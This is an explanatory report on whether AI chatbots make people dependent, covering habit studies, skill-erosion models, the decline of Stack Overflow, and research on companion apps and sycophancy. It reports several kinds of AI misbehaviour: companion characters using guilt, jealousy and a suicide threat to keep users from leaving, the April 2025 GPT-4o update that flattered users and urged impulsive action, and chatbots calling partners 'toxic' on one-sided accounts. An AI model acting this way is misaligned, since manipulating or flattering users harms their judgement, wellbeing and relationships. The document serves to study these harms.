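Displacement makes people dependent on a product only when they can't go back to what they did before. The participant who gave up Facebook for a month could play the piano again, but the villagers in Olken's study couldn't rejoin a savings club that had closed. Habit, a lost skill or the closure of the alternative can prevent people from returning, and some of these obstacles last much longer than others.

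### Habit

In a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital addiction*, Allcott and colleagues measured how long a social media habit lasts. About 2,000 American adults installed software that logged their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments. One was a bonus of $2.50 for each hour people cut from their use over three weeks. The other was a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which people mostly couldn't override on the spot.

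Paying people to use the apps less cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 19 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 fewer. People who had used the apps less for a while evidently wanted them less, which is what economists mean by a habit. But most of the lost use had returned by the second period, which suggests that a habit weakened over a few weeks can regain much of its strength in a few more.

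The limits show why people who could break the habit often don't. Participants weren't paid to set them, yet 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept them until the study ended. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks. Someone who already used an app as much as she wanted to would have little reason to pay for limits.

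Adding the effect of habit to those 22 minutes gives the estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Someone who stays online ten minutes longer than she planned tonight will want the app a little more tomorrow, and her use eventually settles well above what a single lapse would suggest. The 48 minutes are less certain than the 22 because they depend on a model. If habit worked exactly as the model assumes, the limits should have reduced use by more as the weeks passed. Their effect declined slightly instead, perhaps because some people lost motivation.

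The experiment also tested foresight. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began and predicted quite accurately how it would change their use after it ended, which shows they understood that the apps were habit-forming. Becker and Murphy's rational user would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier, but participants' early response was only about 12% of what the model predicts for such a person. The value view requires people to foresee what their use will lead to, and these participants did, at least for their own habits, but they hardly acted on it.

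In their 2026 restatement, Allcott and colleagues stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. That is small compared with the $50 billion to $300 billion or more a year that a single platform may be worth to its users. The participants were adult volunteers studied in the first months of the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population makes the estimated self-control problem larger.

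### How lost skill can trap a whole population

A habit weakens if a person stays away, but a lost skill comes back only with practice, and practice is unrewarding for someone who has become bad at the task. Two models of the consequences date from late 2026. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models a population of workers who do a task either alone or with AI. Each worker has a skill between 0 and 1. Work done alone is worth the worker's skill, and work done with AI is worth a fixed amount, *b*, whoever does it. Practice moves a worker's skill towards 1, and relying on AI moves it towards 0. From time to time, each worker looks at a random colleague and tends to copy them if they are doing better.

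Suppose *b* is 0.6 and everyone starts as an expert. A worker who tries AI earns 0.6 while her colleagues earn 1, so few copy her and AI doesn't spread. It would spread only if *b* rose above 1.

Suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that their skill has fallen to 0. A worker who stops using AI earns almost nothing at first, while her colleagues still earn 0.6. Under Lambiotte's default settings, if workers reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, she needs about four and a half weeks of practice to earn 0.6 on her own. But workers in her position go back to AI after about a week and a half on average. For every ten who try, fewer than six others follow, so the attempt dies out. It succeeds only if *b* is below about 0.32, when workers earn so little with AI that even a half-trained worker looks worth copying.

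| Value of work done with AI (expert work = 1) | If everyone starts as an expert | If everyone starts dependent on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | they stay independent | they return to independent work |
| 0.32 to 1 | they stay independent | they stay with AI |
| Above 1 | they adopt AI | they stay with AI |

In the middle row, both situations are stable, and a population's history determines which one applies. Without skill erosion there would be no middle row, because people would adopt AI when *b* rose above 1 and drop it when *b* fell below 1. Erosion doesn't change the threshold for adopting AI, but it makes returning much harder. Lambiotte compares erosion to a switching cost that applies when people leave AI and grows the longer they have used it.

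This means that a temporary bargain can have permanent effects. Lambiotte adds a little random experimentation to the model and temporarily raises *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. If the increase lasts 15 weeks, all of the simulated populations go back to working mostly without AI, but if it lasts 17 weeks, they all stay dependent on AI even after *b* returns to 0.6. A firm that could foresee this would have a reason to sell cheaply for four months and then raise its price, much as in Farrell and Klemperer's "bargains followed by ripoffs". The model doesn't include firms, so it can't predict whether one would adopt this strategy.

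Whether people can return depends more on how fast they relearn than on how fast they forget. If they relearn twice as fast, they can return whenever *b* is below 0.49 instead of 0.32. Faster forgetting doesn't change that threshold, but it means a shorter bargain is enough to trap people. Training for people who want to work independently again would therefore do more to make a return possible than tools that only slow the loss of skill.

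Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues had published a similar model a month earlier in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026). In their main example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI rises to about 0.925 and reverses only when the benefit falls to about 0.325. Their model also assumes that AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because the results become more alike. That makes it easier to go back, since original work earns more when everyone else's is similar. An AI that produced more varied work would be a better product in most respects, but people would find it harder to give up.

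Neither model uses data on real workers. Both assume that AI-assisted work is worth the same whatever the user's skill, whereas a programmer who can no longer read code probably gets less out of a coding assistant. The modelled workers also copy whatever works well now, without considering later effects. An employer who thought ahead could require regular practice, which would keep the skill from fading.

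### Doctors, pupils and pilots without the machine

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of clinics that began using AI to flag possible growths on the screen. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% after. Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes over the same months caused the drop.

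In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Share of procedures with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
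|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian data, none of the differences between the first and last phases was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five found them more often, and two were unchanged.

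Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the contrast. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital could restore this skill by switching the AI off. Other explanations are less reassuring. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones were still gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss, and a few of them did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase. For the experienced group, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

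Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but cover much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (2026) report several in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with 1,222 people doing tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was gone, they did worse than those who had never had it and were more likely to give up. They hadn't had time to lose a skill built up over years, so the change was probably mostly in how much effort they expected to make.

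*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues in which pupils with unrestricted AI did better than pupils with no AI in practice sessions, but worse in later unassisted work. A version that guided pupils through the problem largely avoided this harm. A company that tracked only minutes of use and return visits wouldn't see how the two versions differed in their effect on unassisted work.

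A pupil who never learns algebra because of a product has no old skill to return to, unlike a doctor who forgets how to spot an adenoma. She may also not know what she is missing, since she can't remember ever being able to do algebra.

Aviation has the longest record on this question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Those are the skills a pilot needs most when the automation fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes the field evidence for deskilling by AI as thin and contested, which seems right for a technology that most professions have used for only a few years.

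### Question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT

A person can rebuild a skill alone, but nobody can rebuild a community alone. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, is the clearest case of an alternative that has withered since chatbots arrived. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

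| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The site's question volume had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT, at an average rate of about 7% a year. If the decline had continued at that pace, programmers would have posted about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The counts leave out deleted questions, and questions from older months have had longer to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

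*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) tries to isolate ChatGPT's share of the decline by comparing Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT was less likely to replace. These include Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and a forum for research mathematicians. A later version of the study put the fall in activity at 25% within six months, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

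Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, doubt estimates of this kind. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical help, such as legal advice or technical support, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts asking for help did not fall, and the data rule out a decline of more than 3.4%. There were too few AI-written posts to hide a drop as large as earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

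They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because activity in the communities was already diverging. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% relative to the hobby groups after the launch, but they had been falling at about 18% a year before it. This is a good reason to distrust a 25% estimate over six months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that chatbots emptied Stack Overflow, where the old trend now predicts more than eighty times the actual figure. The Reddit result shows that not every place where people ask each other for help will empty as Stack Overflow did, though six months was early in ChatGPT's adoption.

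The kinds of question that disappeared also suggest that chatbots contributed to the decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly in popular topics, where chatbots have the most examples to learn from.

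Stack Overflow's head of community argues, in a post quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that predictions of the site's demise confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with a loss of the knowledge itself. That is fair for easy questions, most of which somebody had probably answered years ago, but less reassuring for hard ones. If Han and colleagues' figures for the share of advanced questions held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200 by the end of 2025, even though their share of all questions rose.

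The people who answer seem to be leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which the most highly rated withdrew at an accelerating rate. Earlier research had found that losses were concentrated among newer users. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that on a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to thirteen. It also finds that the site's top contributors had mostly stopped supplying the accepted answers by 2022, so chatbots can't have started that part of the decline.

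Suppose a programmer regrets this change and decides to post one question a week on Stack Overflow instead of asking a chatbot. She raises the monthly total of questions from 969 to about 973. She may wait hours for a reply that a chatbot would give her in seconds, and most of the benefit goes to strangers who find the answer later. Her questions are too few to bring back the experts, who came because there were many people to help, and without the experts other people have no reason to follow her. The site might revive if thousands of people returned on the same day, but each of them would be better off waiting for the others to return first.

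A free chatbot with no engagement target could have drawn programmers away just as well, so none of this required a commercial motive. AI companies have some reason to want such sites to survive, because their models are trained on them. OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content. But a public archive is useful to every AI company, so each would rather another paid for its upkeep.

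Wikipedia seems to have suffered less. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025) that found limited effects of ChatGPT on contributions, although Han and colleagues list Wikipedia among the sites where researchers have documented falling participation. An encyclopedia declines more slowly than a question-and-answer site, because an article stays useful for years after its editors have left. The danger is that people who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot never visit the site and so never start editing it. Contributions could then hold steady for a while even as fewer people become editors.

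### When a product is withdrawn

Suddenly withdrawing a product should reveal who depends on it, but only if observers look at more than how upset people are. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, software developers there became 8.7% less productive in the first week, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). Searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose during the ban and fell back afterwards, so some people were apparently trying to get around it. The drop in productivity shows that developers had found ChatGPT useful, but not that they had become worse at programming without it, since the product was only a few months old. To show that, their output would have to be lower than it was before ChatGPT existed.

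Users react more strongly to changes in companion products. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users said their companions had changed or gone. The company restored the feature for existing customers the next month. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had grown attached to, and brought it back for paying customers within days of users' complaints. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite users' objections.

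These protests show that users were attached to a particular product. They are weaker evidence of an unmet need, because people who lost GPT-4o could talk to its successor or a competitor's chatbot the same day. For some users, such as the man who tried to rebuild his ChatGPT persona elsewhere, the substitute was clearly not good enough. But even people who grieve for a companion may still have friends they can talk to about the loss.

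Distress can also have little to do with the user's own needs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who feared that if he could no longer talk to his companion, she might curl up in a corner of her virtual room forever. Other users have felt guilty about deleting an account. People like this may stay with a product they no longer need, and they would suffer if it closed, whatever alternatives they had.

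Dependence on a product is easier to miss when the user doesn't feel it. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI may feel comfortable working without it, because he doesn't know about the ones he missed. He wouldn't complain about losing the product, yet he might depend on it more than people who do complain.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without AI chatbots, participants rated their stress each time they wanted a chatbot and couldn't use one. They separately reported how they did the task instead and whether there were any tasks they couldn't complete. These reports come much closer to the removal test than the stress ratings do, and would come closer still with a record of how people had done the same tasks before they had chatbots.

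Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to "product sunsetting", a company's decision to shut a product down, among the harmful traits of AI companions. They define harm by comparing a user's life with what it would be like without the companion and with a more responsibly designed version. The first comparison shows the effect of the product, and the second approximates the effect of the incentive. A company offering the more responsible version might give users notice of a shutdown, let them take their conversations elsewhere, or have encouraged them from the start to keep up with friends.

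The bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker could provide a better test than any withdrawal so far, if a buyer closes the app or changes it drastically. Researchers would need to ask users now whom they confided in before they joined and whom they could turn to today, then ask whom they can turn to a month and six months after the change. By the definition, the app would have become load-bearing for someone who had close friends before joining, has none now and still has nobody six months after the change, but not for someone who cried for two weeks and then called her sister.

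## Whether AI chatbots are designed and trained to keep users

A company may design its chatbot to keep users, for example by rewarding daily visits or scripting a reluctant goodbye. A chatbot may also learn such behaviour during training, without anyone at the company choosing it, if the training favours replies that users like and users like a chatbot that agrees with them or seems to need them. The company can delete a script quickly, but it has to notice learned behaviour before it can train the model to stop.

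### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell gives the app notice that a user is about to leave, in time to send one more message.

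To find out how apps use that message, the researchers had an AI model pose as a user of six companion apps. It chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Flourish never tried to make the user stay. The other five did so in an average of 37% of their replies to the goodbye: PolyBuzz in 59%, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 27% and Chai in 14%.

Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time, so the contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives produce these replies. But it is only one app, and it was built for mental health. Among the other five apps, revenue models don't closely predict the results. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Users also write many of the characters on apps such as Character.AI, so a character may try to keep people from leaving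 because a user wrote it that way. In that case, the company's role would be to host the character and show it to new users.

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied the companion's reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

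| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
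| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that these replies raise use after the farewell by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages after the hint, and the averages in the table put the ratio slightly higher. Time rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. The ratios are large partly because hardly anyone keeps writing after a neutral goodbye, and because a user has to send at least one message to hear the "one more thing". Still, 82 seconds is a lot for one sentence to add, given that the new feed component Kuaishou tested added about 25 seconds a day.

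Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of 250 of the conversations that continued, the user repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43% they were polite about it. One user reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond.

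The last column of the table shows that guilt, restraint and demands for an answer made people much more inclined to quit, while the hint didn't. Suppose someone says goodbye once a day and a guilt appeal keeps her for an extra 26 seconds each time. In the earlier example of an app that earns from advertising, with 5% monthly churn, those seconds would bring in about 10 cents a month, and a rise in churn to 5.1% would more than cancel the gain. Actual churn could differ from what people predict after reading one exchange, but if the ratings are even roughly right, a firm that tested its farewells for several months would keep the hint and drop the guilt. In the audit, guilt was more common than the hint, which suggests that the companies had not chosen these replies through careful testing.

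Guilt may be better at keeping users who already feel attached. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a companion that seems distressed appeals to the user's urge to look after others as well as her own need for comfort, so leaving means losing that comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need her. He predicts that such appeals will keep attached users longer, and that people who feel responsible for a companion will have less care left for other people. Neither prediction has much evidence yet. In the farewell experiment, guilt explained none of the extra use, but participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

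### Daily rewards and relationship levels

A product's interface is easier to attribute to the firm than a character's remarks are. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They recorded themselves signing up, exploring each app, paying for a subscription and trying to cancel. They then annotated the recordings and counted 276 manipulative designs, or dark patterns. Many were ordinary sales pressure, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X.

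Other features encourage people to come back. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for their first visit each day. They also assign levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Somebody at each company must have decided to build the currency and levels, because a language model doesn't pick up such systems from its training data.

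These features give users a reason to stay, but they don't obviously weaken a user's alternatives. A person who has reached level 20 with one character would have to start again on a rival app, which is an ordinary switching cost. Her friends are as available as before, unless earning the daily reward takes up time she would have spent with them.

Rauh and colleagues also told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them. Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel, while HiWaifu's made them feel slightly guilty and then walked away. Each was a single reply to a new user. The researchers also used their own judgement to decide when a sales technique becomes a dark pattern, and they did not measure whether the features increased use.

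### People who tried to leave

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Six of these relationships had ended, and 13 participants also shared parts of their chats. One woman recalled that saying goodbye to her Replika made her "second-guess everything", although she ended the relationship. A man who wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid kept going back because its characters moved and talked so realistically. Another woman's companion on Character.AI threatened to kill himself if she left him.

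Chen and Hiniker conclude that firms design AI companions to hold on to their users. The participants' chats are good evidence of what the companions did, but they rarely show who decided it. One companion threatened suicide, but it was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. Another participant's AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages so fast that she had to pay for more. The company earned money from this, but it may have set the message limit without planning the arguments.

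Six of the 16 participants were dating general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The model was probably playing the partner he had asked for, in a manner it had learned from its training, and OpenAI is unlikely to have scripted the line.

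### How training on approval rewards agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further by scoring its replies. The model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The score can combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Signals based on what users like can produce sycophancy, or unwarranted agreement. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. With invented scores, the developer's main signal favours a candid reply, but users prefer flattery:

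| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Users' ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once users' ratings count for more than a third of the score, training favours flattery, even though nobody asked for a flattering chatbot. The developer only gave more weight to a signal that is often useful, since a bad rating usually means something went wrong.

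Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because of this behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

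OpenAI also says that its launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but an A/B test based on ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns seemed to show that users liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

The episode shows that a firm can make its product worse by following what users reward, as the displacement case predicts. It also shows a limit to that case, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days of its release even though it had done well in the company's tests. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". A longer-term measure could detect when people tire of flattery, but it would still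 reward flattery if it made them return.

OpenAI's account is mostly about whether people approve of replies, which they can do without using the product more. Meta connects its models to engagement more directly, through the tests of AI characters that Nie and colleagues described. If characters that express affection or need score better in such tests, Meta will tend to keep them, even if no engineer intended to build a clingy chatbot.

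### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o update was a single failure, which OpenAI soon corrected. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in ordinary use of Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using AI models to classify them so that researchers didn't have to read users' private chats.

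The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show this directly, so the AI classifiers mostly looked for the potential for it. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's delusion, users treating a chatbot as the judge of whether they are good people, and a chatbot writing all of someone's romantic messages. The classifiers rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". When people rated a sample, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of theirs.

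Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At the same rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software.

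To find out whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 others that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, for every kind of disempowerment. When people appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, the share of thumbs-up fell well below average, often because they regretted a message it had written for them. When they appeared to have adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, probably because people with a false belief, unlike those who regret a message, usually don't know that something went wrong.

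Users' ratings alone would therefore tend to reward some of this behaviour. But the people who leave ratings aren't typical, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training has the same bias. They used a *preference model*, an AI system that learns which replies people prefer and scores new ones accordingly. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model selected the replies it scored highest. If it scored disempowering replies higher, they would have made up a larger share of the selected replies as it chose from larger sets. Their share hardly changed in either direction. This particular preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, evidently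 didn't have the bias found in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the behaviour either.

The study is less informative about displacement. It counts a lost skill as disempowerment only if the skill helps people see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who can no longer find her way without a map isn't disempowered by this definition. The study also looked for dependence, and in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. But the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had contributed to the collapse or the user had turned to Claude because of it.

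### Firms' safeguards against reliance

AI companies have adopted policies that could reduce how much people use their products. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that replies falling short of its standards dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced a test called "Emotional Reliance", which uses an AI model to check ChatGPT's replies against the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. To develop such safeguards, OpenAI maps possible harms, measures them, has outside experts review its definitions and then retrains the model.

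A chatbot that tells a lonely user to ring a friend may lose a conversation, so these changes are evidence against the view that OpenAI will do whatever increases attachment. They also show that training can reduce behaviour that training produced. But OpenAI writes the policy, builds the test and reports the score. A test of individual replies also can't detect dependence that builds slowly. Every reply a user receives in a year could comply with the policy, and the user could still end up with nobody else to talk to. To detect that, OpenAI would have to ask users about the rest of their lives, as Meta did in its surveys of problematic use.

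Results for more recent models are mixed, and they combine user wellbeing with other safety issues. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included wellbeing, child safety and bias. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5, and responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and applied limits for under-18s more consistently. A model's results on these broad measures and how much people rely on it could change independently.

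### Longer use or weaker alternatives

Most of the designs described here are meant to get people to use a chatbot for longer or more often. A hint at the end of a conversation and a daily reward both delay whatever the user was going to do next, whether seeing a friend or opening another app. None of the audits found a feature that a company had built to damage its users' friendships or skills.

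A few of the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study competed with particular people. One woman's companion acted jealous of her boyfriend and sent notifications while she was visiting him, asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". Another objected to the dress a woman planned to wear to a party. When a woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, a third companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and that he would always support her. These are the closest examples to an attack on users' alternatives, but they come from three people, and jealousy is also common in the romantic fiction that such characters imitate. A fourth companion encouraged its user to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would "always have" it.

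The conversations with Claude contain evidence against such a design. In some of the most severe cases of reliance, users avoided other sources of support even though Claude had recommended them. Anthropic would probably not have trained Claude to recommend other support if it had wanted to isolate its users.

Sycophancy could harm users' other relationships even if no developer intends it, because people often ask chatbots about someone else. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. Claude called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and some users ended relationships based on its judgments. Some of those partners may well have been abusive, and a transcript isn't enough to tell. But one of Chen and Hiniker's participants talked to her companion about problems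 with her boyfriend because she could count on it to say that she was right and he was wrong. If users reward that kind of answer, training on their approval will make it more common.

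## Whether AI chatbots draw people away from other people

A chatbot that always takes the user's side could make friends and family seem harder to talk to. In randomised trials, such chatbots have slightly shifted people's preferences, and one recent experiment suggests that using any chatbot takes up some of the time people would otherwise spend with others. There is hardly any evidence on whether friendships lapse as a result, since the longest trial lasted four weeks.

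### Sycophantic chatbots and close relationships

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults. The researchers built two main chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one to agree with users and support their views. They made the other neutral by removing any affirming language from its replies before users saw them.

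In the first study, people said they wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from a chatbot, but valued practical advice about equally from either. In the second study, people discussed a problem of their own with one of the two chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and validation, the kinds of support people usually want from friends, but no higher for practical advice.

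In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making that person understand would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. Both differences were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), but people who feel they have talked a problem through have less reason to call a friend about it.

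The main trial followed 1,364 people for three weeks, each randomly assigned a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, mostly about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used a sycophantic chatbot than among those who used a neutral one. The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but was less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). By the end, the sycophantic group felt 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

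These results show that people's preferences shifted slightly, with no change in how they spent their time. If one person were picked at random from each chatbot group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. The trial can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the researchers measured satisfaction every week but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys.

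Ibrahim and colleagues tested separately, with 1,099 people, whether a chatbot that sides with the user in a quarrel turns the user against the other person. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Their analysis of the main trial suggests instead that satisfaction fell because people felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by their friends.

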